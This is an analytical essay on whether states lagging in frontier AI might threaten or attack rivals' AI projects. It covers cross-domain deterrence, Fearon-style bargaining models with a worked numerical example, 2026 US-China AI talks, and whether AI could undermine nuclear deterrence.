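# Threats of War against States Developing Advanced AI: Cross-Domain Deterrence and Treaty Design

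## What it means to deter AI development with threats from other fields

A state with a large army, perhaps with nuclear weapons, may conclude that a rival's artificial intelligence (AI) project will soon produce systems it cannot defend against. It can try to catch up, propose a treaty, or threaten to hurt the rival unless the work stops. The threat can come from a different field, such as missile strikes on data centres, a cyberattack on their power supply, or a trade embargo. Strategists use the term *cross-domain deterrence* for the attempt to discourage an action in one field with a threat in another. They developed the idea for satellites and computer networks, and some now apply it to AI. The best-known proposal is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes as a deterrence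 regime in which rivals sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance.

### Who has frontier capability

Frontier capability is the ability to train and run AI systems at or near the most advanced level in the world. Few organisations have it. In late 2026 the strongest public systems come from three US companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and Chinese developers follow some months behind. Cost and hardware keep the group small: frontier training takes many thousands of advanced chips, as Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, point out. (Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, MIRI, a nonprofit that wants governments to be able to halt frontier AI.)

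A lagging state is one without frontier AI capability, even if its military is strong. Russia is a lagging state despite its nuclear warheads, and so are most middle powers, meaning states with real economic or diplomatic weight that are not superpowers. China has frontier capability by any reasonable definition, but it trails the United States and depends partly on chips that the US government controls, so its government could come to share the fears of a lagging state.

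Some analysts expect a gap of some months between a leader and a follower to grow because of automated AI research, in which companies use their best systems to write the code and run the experiments that produce the next ones. If the leader improves by one step a month, a follower six months behind trails by six steps. If automation lifts both to three steps a month, the follower is still six months behind but now trails by eighteen steps. If better systems also speed up research more than weaker ones do, the gap in months grows too.

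The leading state might eventually gain what strategists call a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder can impose its will on every rival and keep doing so. The usual candidate for providing it is superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. But a lead in AI might not produce that kind of power. Barnett and Scher count converting one into the other among the hard problems that a US national project would face. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, adds that developing a capability doesn't ensure that an army will absorb it. She also cites Edward Geist's argument that AI may help armies deceive each other, in which case nuclear forces would stay hidden and nuclear deterrence would hold. These are good reasons for a lagging state to stay calm, but they are less useful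 to a government that has to plan for the possibility that they are wrong.

### Deterrence, compellence and attacking early

Deterrence means discouraging an action by threatening to defeat or punish it. Threatening to defeat it is called deterrence by denial. For example, Germany gave up its plan to invade Britain in 1940 after the Royal Air Force held out, because without control of the air the invasion fleet would have had to face the Royal Navy. Deterrence by punishment leaves the action possible but threatens harm that would outweigh the gain, as when a nuclear power threatens to destroy the cities of anyone who attacks it.

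Compellence uses threats to make a state stop or reverse something it is already doing. Lindsay and Gartzke (2016), in *Cybersecurity and Cross-Domain Deterrence*, illustrate how this differs from deterrence with a gunman, who deters by saying "Don't come any closer or I'll shoot" and compels by saying "Give me your wallet or I'll shoot." They also note that the two blur easily because states like to present their demands as defensive.

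The difference between deterrence and compellence matters for AI because US and Chinese companies are already training frontier systems. A demand that they stop is compellence, even if the state making it calls it deterrence. A demand that they never start some further project, such as a training run above a certain size, is closer to deterrence. A demand to stop is harder to meet because the target has to give up work in progress and be seen to do so.

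If the threat fails, the state that made it has to decide whether to carry it out. A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming more dangerous later. The standard example is Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, which was meant to keep Iraq from getting a nuclear bomb. A preemptive attack aims to forestall an enemy attack that the attacker believes is imminent, which is how Israel justified destroying Egypt's air force on the ground in June 1967. An attack on an AI project would almost always be preventive, because the attacker would fear what the project's owner could do with the results in a year or in five, rather than an imminent attack. That fear arises from a commitment problem, in which a deal would suit both sides but the side growing stronger cannot bind itself to keep it.

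Lonergan doubts that threats can deter the development of superintelligence. The threatening state would have to say what it forbids, and nobody can yet describe the forbidden system precisely or name reliable signs that a rival is close to it. There is also no clear moment at which a state goes from not having superintelligence to having it. And if everyone believes that the prize is enormous, few punishments will outweigh it. She thinks it more feasible to deter particular military uses of AI. But she leaves open the possibility of cross-domain deterrence, because power stations, data centres and the supply of advanced chips are physical things that a rival can hold at risk.

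### Why threats from another field are hard to read

Jon Lindsay and Erik Gartzke, who edited the standard work, *Cross-Domain Deterrence: Strategy in an Era of Complexity* (2019), define cross-domain deterrence as the use of threats in one domain, or a combination of different threats, to prevent actions in another domain "that would change the ..." (quoted in Sweijs and Zilincik, *Cross Domain Deterrence and Hybrid Conflict*, 2019). The military domains are land, sea, air, space and cyberspace, though many authors add trade and diplomacy.

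The term "status quo" in that definition fits AI badly. In most disputes the status quo is something fixed, such as a border or a government, but in AI it is ongoing development. A leading state can say that it is merely carrying on as before, while a lagging state can say that this will overturn the balance of power, so each could sincerely call its own position defensive.

States practised cross-domain deterrence long before it had a name. Lindsay and Gartzke's earlier chapter, from 2016, gives the example of Sparta and Athens, which tried to deter each other, Sparta with its army and Athens with its navy. They went to war anyway, and their reliance on different forces prolonged the war. The term spread in the US defence establishment around 2010, when the Pentagon convened a working group on the problem. Its members worried most about uncertainty. Without a history of use, or common norms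 about what is proportionate, one side's attempt to calm a crisis could provoke the other into striking first.

The two authors explain part of the trouble by distinguishing two uses of a weapon, winning and warning. Some capabilities help a state win a fight, while others help it prevent one by convincing an opponent that its threats are serious. Ground troops stationed in an ally's territory are good at warning, because they can't easily leave and an attacker would have to kill them. Cyber operations are nearly the opposite, because a state that reveals how it could break into a rival's network shows the rival what to repair, and a state that keeps the method secret can make only a vague threat. A lagging state that hopes to stop an AI project by hacking therefore has a tool that may work once but is a poor threat. Missiles make a very clear threat, but others may not believe that the state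 would use them over a computing project.

Proportion is harder to judge when a threat comes from a different field than the act it is meant to deter. Sweijs and Zilincik observe that opponents believe a threat more readily when it seems proportionate, and that a threat of nuclear attack in answer to cyber espionage would persuade nobody. Within one field, a proportionate response is fairly obvious, since a state can answer a tariff with a tariff or an attack on a ship with an attack on a ship. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote in the 1960s of a tendency to keep a conflict "in the same currency", which helps an opponent see what an act is a reply to and what response further acts will bring.

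States have no agreed way to compare the severity of attacks in different fields. Manzo gives an example in *Deterrence and Escalation in Cross-domain Operations* (2011). An adversary disables American reconnaissance satellites, perhaps by jamming them and without any explosion. The United States decides to replace them with reconnaissance aircraft, and bombs the adversary's air defences so the aircraft can get through safely. American planners consider this proportionate because it only restores what they lost, but the adversary sees its homeland being bombed because it interfered with satellites. Manzo argues that states disagree in this way because they have no shared escalation ladder that includes attacks in space and cyberspace. An escalation ladder is an ordered list of hostile measures from mild to extreme, with the thresholds between them. States had a rough one during the Cold War,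 running from conventional through chemical and biological to nuclear weapons. Manzo proposes judging an attack by its real effects, whatever field it takes place in.

That remedy makes sense for satellites but helps less with AI, because the harm that would justify the attack hasn't happened yet and the two sides disagree about whether it ever will. A lagging state that destroys an empty data centre may consider this a modest response to a mortal danger. The state that hosts the data centre sees an unprovoked attack on its territory and on a private company, over research that broke no rule it had accepted. As Lonergan notes, the company's involvement also complicates deterrence, because the company receiving the threat may not want what its government wants.

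Crossing fields adds danger, but it also gives a state options short of war. Peter Schram has modelled low-level operations that weaken a rising power, which he calls "hassling". According to a summary by cPASS, the University of California San Diego centre that Gartzke directs, hassling can avert a preventive war and leave the states involved better off where the rising power rules out a peaceful bargain. If that carries over to AI, quiet sabotage might sometimes replace a bombing. But the victim would also have to see the sabotage as limited, and Manzo's example shows how easily that can fail.

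### Agreements on AI, proposed and actual

The alternative to threats is a multilateral AI regime, an agreement among several states to limit, monitor or pool the development of advanced AI. Proposals differ mainly in how they affect the race to develop it. Under a **halt**, all parties stop frontier development until they have good reason to think it is safe to resume. In a **joint project**, they build the most advanced systems together and share control, which ends the race among members but leaves outsiders uncertain how members will use the systems. Under **shared standards with inspection**, each state continues its own development within common limits, and inspectors check that it complies.

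Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war in four possible futures. They rate it low under a halt, high under either a US national project or a world of mutual sabotage threats, and in between for a lightly regulated private race, which is roughly the present situation. These ratings are the judgements of two researchers who favour a halt. The low rating is for a halt that works, so it is a poor guide to the risk of war while states are negotiating one or after one of them cheats. The high rating for mutual sabotage is more informative, because Barnett and Scher see merit in that arrangement, which would slow AI down and needs little cooperation. They worry that it stays stable only while rivals can monitor and sabotage each other's projects.

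AI systems are also hard to inspect. Fujimoto and Benz recall that two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, looked identical from outside, and that the treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned only the SS-20. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons. No comparable instrument can measure what an AI system will do. Chips and buildings are easier to count, so inspectors would probably rely mostly on them to verify an AI agreement.

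As of late 2026, no treaty halts or caps frontier AI development. The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, is binding, but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law and excludes national defence. The two leading powers, the United States and China, have only held talks, mostly recent ones. In May 2026, after President Donald Trump visited Beijing, China's foreign ministry announced that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported in September that the first session took place within the trade negotiations.

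Later the same month, Trump received President Xi Jinping in Washington. The two countries agreed to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents, hold a further AI dialogue in November, and sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). The White House text uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the Chinese text uses "AI". Trump dislikes the word "artificial" and uses "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*), so the channel isn't an agreement about superintelligence in the technical sense.

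The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a thin source, reports that they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety and that Washington had tightened its controls on chip exports to China just before the meeting. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that both leaders want humans always to take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Such a commitment would be valuable, although Lonergan noted a year earlier that the two countries had struggled to agree on what human control means. A global agreement looks distant, judging by the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

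The reported terms don't mention force, and they give neither side a right to inspect the other's data centres or impose penalties. Force appears only in drafts. One draft treaty, which no state has signed, uses "protective action" to mean measures against forbidden AI development, up to and including military strikes. A state that threatened a rival's AI project today would do so without the backing of any agreement on AI.

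## Why a state that is falling behind might choose force

War destroys lives, money and equipment. If two governments could foresee how a war between them would end, both would do better to agree on that result without fighting. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) shows that under very broad conditions a settlement exists that both sides would prefer to war. It gives essentially two reasons why rational leaders might still fail to reach one.

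One reason a state that is falling behind might choose force is that governments have private information and reasons to misrepresent it. In early 1904 Russian leaders felt almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan knew more about both armies but had no good way to share what it knew, because the Russians would not have believed a boast and explaining the war plan would have spoiled it. A government with a secret AI system would be in a similar position, because showing a rival what the system can do could help the rival defend against it.

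The other reason is the commitment problem, which can arise even if both sides know everything about each other. No court or police force can make a powerful state keep its word. Fearon compares such states to two gunslingers in a town without a sheriff. Each would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back, so neither can trust a truce.

With AI, the motive for war would come from a shift in power over time. A rising rival will want to rewrite any deal once it is stronger, so the state falling behind may prefer to fight before then. Fearon thought this preventive motive had historically mattered more than the fear of an imminent attack. He cites the historian A.J.P. Taylor, who judged that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

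Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argued that such shifts are dangerous because they are large and rapid. If power shifts slowly, the rising state can compensate the declining state for each year's small loss with a concession that same year. If power shifts suddenly, no immediate concession is large enough, and the rising state will want to break any promise about the future. The declining state foresees this and uses force while it is still strong.

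Powell also pointed out that better information doesn't always prevent war. In the 1930s the British government was unsure what Hitler wanted and made concessions in the hope of satisfying him. As his aims became clearer, British leaders became convinced that they would rather fight him than satisfy him, and this led to war.

### A worked example

A small model shows how large the shift has to be. Suppose that two states divide something valuable every year, such as trade, territory or influence over their neighbours. Count one year's worth of it as 1. Four numbers then describe the lagging state's choice:

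- *p* is the share it would secure for good by fighting today.
- *q* is the share it can expect each year from next year on, if it stays at peace and its rival pulls ahead.
- *c* is what a war would cost it, in years' worth of the stakes.
- *d* is how much it values next year compared with this year. At *d* = 0.9, it values a gain next year at 90% of the same gain now.

With discounting, a share of 1 every year forever is worth 1/(1 − *d*). Fighting today is therefore worth *p*/(1 − *d*) − *c*. The most that the rival can offer for peace is everything this year, which is worth 1. From next year on the lagging state gets only *q*, which is worth *dq*/(1 − *d*) in all. No offer can prevent war when

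*p*/(1 − *d*) − *c* > 1 + *dq*/(1 − *d*),

which simplifies to

*p* − *dq* > (1 − *d*)(1 + *c*).

The rival could promise more than *q* in later years, but by then it will be strong enough to break the promise, so the lagging state ignores it. This step in the algebra reflects the commitment problem. The rival might even hold the lagging state to a little less than *q*, since fighting would bring losses later too, and this would strengthen the case for fighting now.

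Let *p* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.9. A full share every year forever is then worth 10, and half of it is worth 5. If war costs 0.2, fighting is worth 4.8. In a severe case, the rival's AI leaves the lagging state with *q* = 0.05. Peace is then worth at most 1 + 0.45 = 1.45, so the state fights. In a mild case, with *q* = 0.45, peace is worth up to 1 + 4.05 = 5.05, and the two can reach a deal if the rival gives up at least three-quarters of this year's stakes.

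A real government would not know which case it was in. It would have to weigh the two by how likely it thought each was, and the cost of war determines how much suspicion is enough:

| Cost of war (*c*) | Value of fighting | Chance of the severe case above which the state fights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4.8 | about 7% |
| 1 | 4.0 | about 29% |
| 2 | 3.0 | about 57% |
| 3.55 | 1.45 | 100% |

Above a cost of 3.55, the lagging state stays at peace even if it is certain of the severe case.

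The 7% is not an estimate for any real state. It is so low partly because peace is only slightly better than war in the mild case. If the mild case left the lagging state's share unchanged at 0.5, the threshold would be about 17%. The more reliable finding is the general pattern that a small suspicion can be enough when leaders expect war to do little harm, but they need to be fairly sure when they expect it to do a lot. The harm from a nuclear exchange would far exceed the value of 3.55 years of almost anything that two states might dispute. Leaders who accept this model's logic would therefore attack a nuclear power only if they expected the fighting to stay limited or believed their own state's survival was at stake.

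### When a strike only buys time

The example assumes that war permanently settles how the stakes are divided. Bombing data centres would not do that, since the rival would keep its engineers, research and money. If a strike instead delayed the severe case by some years, the lagging state would keep half of the stakes during the delay and then drop to 0.05 anyway.

Each year of delay preserves a share of 0.45, so a one-year delay is worth about 0.41 after discounting (0.9 × 0.45). The rival can offer more than that by handing over its own half of this year's stakes, worth 0.5, so a deal is possible even if the strike would cost nothing. A two-year delay is worth 0.77, and the strike beats every offer only if it costs less than 0.27. For a three-year delay, that limit rises to 0.60. Both limits are far below the limit of 3.55 for a war that settles everything.

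A strike that merely delays the rival makes sense only if the lagging state would lose little by attacking or could make good use of the delay. It might use the time to catch up, or to negotiate a treaty from a better position. It might also strike again when the delay ends, though the rival would probably have spread out and protected its data centres by then.

A treaty that limits AI is meant to keep *q* from falling. Unlike a leader's promise to be generous later, it restrains the growth in power that would make such a promise worthless. But if the cost of war is low, the treaty has to prevent nearly all of the shift in power. If the rival offers nothing beyond the current equal split, *q* has to stay above about 0.48 when the cost is 0.2, but only above 0.28 when the cost is 2.

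The lagging state also has to believe that its rival is complying. If cheating would lead to the severe case and compliance to the mild one, the thresholds in the table apply to how strongly the lagging state suspects cheating. A treaty that every party obeys can therefore still fail to keep the peace if the parties can't show each other that they are complying.

### How the conditions apply to AI

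Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, applied this kind of reasoning to AI for RAND, a US policy research organisation. They study artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad spectrum of tasks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised a later version of the study in his newsletter. As Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, reports, the study lists four things that leaders would weigh:

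- the kind of shift in power they expect
- how well an attack or other preventive measure would work
- what it would cost
- whether they think that conflict with the rival, or extreme demands from it, will come anyway

Leaders have the strongest reason to attack if they expect a large, fast and lasting shift in power. They would expect one if they think AGI will bring explosive economic growth and a decisive military advantage, and that whoever gets there first will stay ahead. In the worked example, this corresponds to a large, immediate and permanent fall in *q*. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armies, a lagging state has time to catch up and much less reason to fight.

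Fast research alone would not produce such a shift if the army failed to absorb the results, a risk Lonergan warned about. But an advantage in cyber operations might need little new equipment, so a lagging state would have to judge which kind of advantage its rival was about to gain.

Burdette and Demelash considered three scenarios and concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They also found that a preventive war is more likely to be an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion. A more pessimistic essay on the forum LessWrong, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, starts from Fearon's two causes of war and finds a significant risk of war in the period before one state develops superintelligence. No state has yet been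 in this position, so neither estimate can be based on past cases.

The finding about monopolies implies that the leader is more likely to attack than the lagging state. One plausible reason is that a state that already has AGI might expect to win quickly and suffer little, whereas a lagging state would be attacking a rival at least as strong as itself. But if the lagging state expects the leader to attack it later to protect a monopoly, it has a stronger reason to act early.

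The study suggests making attacks less attractive by spreading data centres out, hardening them and building spare capacity. A strike would then be harder to carry out and would delay the target's AI development less. These measures would discourage a raid on a few critical buildings, but they would not reduce the fear that leads a lagging state to consider one.

### Whether a race makes war more likely

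Some Americans want the US government to race China to superintelligence. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the case for such a race is self-defeating. That case assumes that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with their survival. If both assumptions hold, China and Russia would also recognize this advantage, regard a US project as a threat to their existence, and have reason to attack it before it was finished.

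Katzke and Futerman consider three ways out:

- The rivals might not realise what is at stake, but this contradicts the assumption that they are well informed.
- The project might stay secret, but it would probably be too big to hide.
- The rivals might hold back because they expect to win the race themselves, but then the race is close and the United States can't count on winning it.

Nuclear weapons might not deter the attack, because the attacker could use cyber operations or conventional missiles and hope that the victim, also wanting to avoid nuclear war, would limit its response. The attacker might prefer that risk to a future in which its own nuclear deterrent no longer worked.

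This argument has an acknowledged limit. It is not a claim that superintelligence would give anyone a decisive advantage, only that people who believe it would should expect rivals to react accordingly. If that belief is false, the reasons to race and to attack both weaken. The argument is therefore most useful against someone who wants to race and thinks the race would be safe.

Katzke and Futerman describe the situation as a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race even though both would be better off if neither did. In a trust dilemma, each side most prefers mutual restraint and races only if it expects the other to race. They favour the second description because winning would also be dangerous. The winner might lose control of a system powerful enough to defeat armies, or whoever controlled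 the system might use it to overthrow democracy at home.

Others are less sure. RAND reported in its newsletter that a game-theory study had found the race could turn out to be a prisoner's dilemma. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, adds shared dangers such as misuse and loss of control to a model of the race, and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation. The disagreement is largely about what a government thinks it would win. A government has a motive to race even against a restrained rival if it expects a safe and lasting victory, but not if it expects that victory might destroy it too.

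Whether the situation is a trust dilemma matters because the remedies differ. Fearon wrote in 1995 that two states should find it easy to resolve a pure trust dilemma by talking. Talking does not help the gunslingers, because each still wants to shoot first. With AI, even a trust dilemma would be hard to resolve if neither state could check what the other was doing. Katzke and Futerman answer that inspectors could easily tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI, but this seems doubtful while the most advanced systems are commercial products.

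In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (October 2026) describe three dangers of racing: a rival might win, the race might start a war, and humanity might lose control of AI. They give several ways a race could lead to war without anyone planning a preventive attack. It would speed up the automation of warfare and leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. A weaker nuclear power that was losing ground might hand launch decisions to machines. And because governments can't count AI capabilities as they count missiles, two of them could each conclude that they would win, much as Russia misjudged Japan in 1904. A secret cyberattack could make this worse, since the victim might enter a confrontation without knowing that its systems no longer worked.

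They argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that the United States should avoid provoking it into doing so. They also mention the more hopeful possibility that AGI might help states make binding commitments, which would address the commitment problem directly. A rising state could offer much more today if it could prove that it was unable to break its promises. But this would help avert a preventive war only if the technology for making binding commitments arrived before the technology that other states feared.

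### Whether AI can undo nuclear deterrence

A state that can still destroy its rival's cities after any attack is very hard to conquer, so it keeps a high *q* on the matters it cares about most, whatever happens in AI. The case for a preventive attack by a nuclear-armed state therefore depends heavily on whether AI could take that ability away.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects superintelligent systems to find an adversary's nuclear weapons with better sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones, as Goldstein and Salib (2025) recount in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*.

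Fearon, whose 1995 article explained why a large shift in power can cause war, doubts that AI will produce such a shift between nuclear powers. In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that a state would need either a first strike that disarmed its enemy or a nearly perfect defence to escape nuclear deterrence.

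A disarming strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at almost the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. However capable the AI was, it would have no real test data for estimating the chance of success. The defender could also keep making the strike harder by building decoys, disconnecting its command systems from outside networks, or moving its forces according to coin flips that no computer can predict.

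Missile defence has a similar problem, because missiles are only one way to deliver a bomb. A state that feared losing its deterrent could hide weapons on the seabed or smuggle them into the enemy's country. Russia has already developed a nuclear-powered torpedo, Poseidon, apparently in part because it worried about US missile defences.

Fearon illustrates the result with North Korea, which has about 2% of China's population and a tiny economy but is quite secure against invasion because it has nuclear weapons. He compares past wars between great powers to wrestling, where the stronger side wins, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more may therefore prevail even if the other has a better army. Even an enormous economic boom from AI would not let the leading state safely invade a nuclear-armed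 one.

This is a strong argument against attacking out of fear of conquest, but it doesn't address everything a government might worry about. Fearon expects AI to help armies fight opponents that lack nuclear weapons and take minor territory from opponents that have them. His argument doesn't apply to a lagging state without a nuclear arsenal. He also accepts that partial improvements in the ability to strike first could start a costly arms race and make a crisis more dangerous.

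There is also a technical objection. Pimpale's blog post *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* argues that defenders have countermeasures, but that an attacker with better AI would move faster and could keep finding ways around them. He thinks satellites and image analysis could locate most of a country's mobile launchers even after they dispersed, though tunnels and decoys would help hide them. The attacker's speed is a real concern for a country with a small arsenal and few submarines. But finding most of the launchers is not enough when a handful of surviving warheads can destroy several cities, and the attacker would have to trust a plan it had never tried.

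Goldstein and Salib are also unsure that AI could disarm a nuclear power. They note that nuclear weapons are fairly simple machines and are not networked, and that seawater limits what any sensor can learn about a submarine. They worry about how governments would behave if they thought AI might disarm them. A government could let more officers launch the weapons, so that killing the president would not prevent retaliation. It could build a "dead hand" system that launches automatically, or threaten to explode a hidden stockpile and bring on a nuclear winter. Each step might preserve deterrence while making an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely.

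The countermeasures that reassure Fearon can be expensive as well as dangerous. Powell's article describes a separate path to war, in which a state chooses to fight because deterring its rival forever would cost more than trying to remove the threat once. A lagging state might reason this way if it had to keep buying new submarines, decoys and shelters to keep up with a rival's AI. If the rival also had nuclear weapons, though, this spending would have to be very large before war looked like the better option.

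Goldstein and Salib add that nuclear weapons protect a country's territory much better than its influence abroad. Even if deterrence holds, the winner of an AI race could win proxy wars and push its rivals out of contested regions. A lagging nuclear power would lose a good deal, but it would have little reason to risk its cities over that loss.

### What leaders believe

In the same collection as Fearon's paper, Karl Mueller of RAND argues that the facts about AI matter less for stability than what leaders believe about them. An attack that disarms a nuclear power may be impossible, but a government that expects one could still act. Rendall and colleagues likewise warn that unjustified fears of a first strike might make states quick to use force in a crisis. Mueller's example is Japan, which chose a disastrous war in 1941 because it saw no acceptable alternative. He thinks it plausible that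 Chinese leaders facing decisive defeat in the AI race would feel much the same.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that in RAND exercises about the US response to the arrival of AGI, participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage called for a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's usual procedures. People in an exercise don't bear the consequences of their advice, so this is weak evidence about what a real cabinet would do. But the exercises do show that people can respond very differently to the same event because they disagree about what the technology does.

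Beliefs can also make war less likely. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, and then to copy the results and put them to better use. They might also doubt that Washington could control a system owned by a private company. A government that thinks this way would rather spy on American laboratories than bomb them.

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist with another paper in the collection, considers ambiguity the main danger. During the long period before AGI arrives, governments can't tell how far their rivals have progressed or what they intend, so they may assume the worst. She compares this with the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union had repeated crises while learning to live with nuclear weapons. She concludes that faster development might be safer if governments can watch each other's progress through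 published tests, estimates of computing power and similar signs. AGI might then help them predict how a crisis would unfold.

Her argument depends largely on the proviso about openness. Kreps admits that a state which discloses its progress could lose out to one that doesn't, so a fast race might well be secretive. Miles Brundage, who also contributed a paper, thinks speed is itself dangerous because competitors cut corners on safety and security. They also disagree about timing. Kreps assumes full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is right, governments would have very little time to build the openness she relies on.

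Clearer information can also make a state more or less likely to attack. In the worked example with a war cost of 2, a government that sees a 40% chance of the severe case stays at peace, but it attacks if better information convinces it that the severe case is real. Clearer knowledge of Hitler's aims brought Britain to war in much the same way. At a war cost of 0.2, a government that sees a 10% chance of the severe case attacks, though good evidence for the mild case would have stopped it. If Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence will survive, openness should calm nuclear powers by showing them that their deterrents will hold, but it might confirm the fears of a state without nuclear weapons.

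## Which states without frontier AI could make such a threat

The countries with the most to fear from a rival's AI are often the least able to threaten that rival. A country without nuclear weapons could lose its independence to a superpower with far better AI, but it has few ways to hurt that superpower. Russia could do enormous damage to the United States, but its nuclear weapons also protect it from conquest, so it has less reason to threaten war over AI.

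The threats a state without frontier AI can make depend on what it already has. Some have nuclear arsenals, some make the machines, materials or chips that frontier developers need, and some host foreign companies' data centres. Most have none of these assets. A rival will believe a threat only if the state could carry it out and would rather do so than back down. The second condition is usually harder to meet.

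### Nuclear-armed states

Russia is the standard example of a nuclear power with little prospect of catching up in AI. Oscar Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* is mainly about China, but it notes that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage a rival's project because it can't otherwise compete. Russia's missiles can reach any data centre in the United States, and its intelligence services have long experience of hacking and deniable sabotage.

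Other nuclear-armed states are worse placed to threaten the United States. Britain and France are its allies, and Britain draws its submarine missiles from a stock that the US Navy maintains. India's missiles can reach China but not the US mainland. North Korea's missiles can probably reach it, but launching a nuclear attack would bring down the regime that the country's weapons exist to protect.

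Nuclear threats are also poorly suited to deterring AI projects. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (Amadori, Alfour and colleagues, 2025) calls any nuclear red line against AI "both hazy and terminal". It is hazy because, as Delaney points out, the leading state could add computing power so gradually that no single step looked like a reason to attack. It is terminal because a state can't carry out a small part of a nuclear war and then wait for a response.

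Delaney also responds to the first problem by arguing that vague lines can deter. NATO has never said exactly what a Russian jet would have to do before an ally shot it down, yet Russia would probably fly more aggressively if it knew that nobody would ever shoot. But vague lines work best when the punishment is modest, as it is for a stray aircraft. A government unsure where the line is may still be sure that nobody will start a nuclear war over a new data centre.

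A nuclear power also has less need to make the threat. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani told 80,000 Hours in an interview that they, like Fearon, expect a secure second strike (the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack) to limit what a stronger rival can impose. If so, Russia's most credible threat would be to respond if someone used AI against its nuclear deterrent, for example to track its submarines or break into its command systems. That would be easier to believe than a threat against AI research in general, and it would not restrict the research itself.

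The danger is that leaders might stop trusting their deterrent. The LessWrong post *Some country will control superintelligence* estimates a more than 5% chance that fear of an enemy superintelligence leads to global nuclear war. That is one writer's guess, but even a much smaller chance would matter given the harm such a war would do.

### What the Russian president has said

President Vladimir Putin's recent remarks suggest that he worries more about dependence than about conquest. At a conference held by the state-controlled bank Sber on 26 November 2026, he said that having the latest generation of AI does not guarantee technological superiority, according to Sputnik's *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026). He also warned that Russia must avoid a situation where someone "presses a button" and everything stops working. According to Kommersant's *Путин*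 (2026), he added that outsiders might secretly use software for their own ends, and recalled that foreign partners had simply left and put Russian businesses in difficulty.

He proposed domestic remedies: Russian models, new data centres and nuclear power plants to supply them. He said that AI could become a powerful weapon and that nobody must use it against Russia's interests. But in Sputnik's account of the speech, he neither demanded that another country stop developing AI nor threatened force if it didn't.

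Russian outlets disagree about how much importance Putin gave to leading in AI in his new speech. He had once said that whoever gained a monopoly in AI would rule the world. RBC's *Путин пересмотрел свои слова о «властелине мира» в сфере ИИ* (2026) treats the speech as a retreat from that claim, whereas Infox.ru's *Страна-лидер в ИИ станет властелином миро* (2026) reports that he repeated it and reminded the audience that he had said so ten years earlier. He may have done both. A week before the speech, after meeting Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, he had claimed that Russia has a global advantage in AI and said that the three leaders had discussed the threats AI poses, according to AiF's *Путин отметил глобальное преимущество РФ в сфере искусственного интеллекта* (2026).

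Russia's president wants investment in Russian AI and so has reason to sound confident, which makes these speeches weak evidence of what he believes in private. But compellence requires a clear demand, and a leader who says his country is ahead in AI would find it awkward to demand that other countries stop developing it because his own is behind.

### States that supply a step in chipmaking

Advanced AI chips depend on companies in several countries. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that sells the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of the world's advanced chips. South Korean companies make most of the fast memory used with them, and Japanese companies make much of the light-sensitive coating that chip factories use.

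A threat to stop these exports is easier to believe than a missile threat. Governments already license such exports, and the Dutch government has kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China for years. A government can also begin by delaying one shipment and add restrictions later. These measures need not kill anyone, and the government can reverse them.

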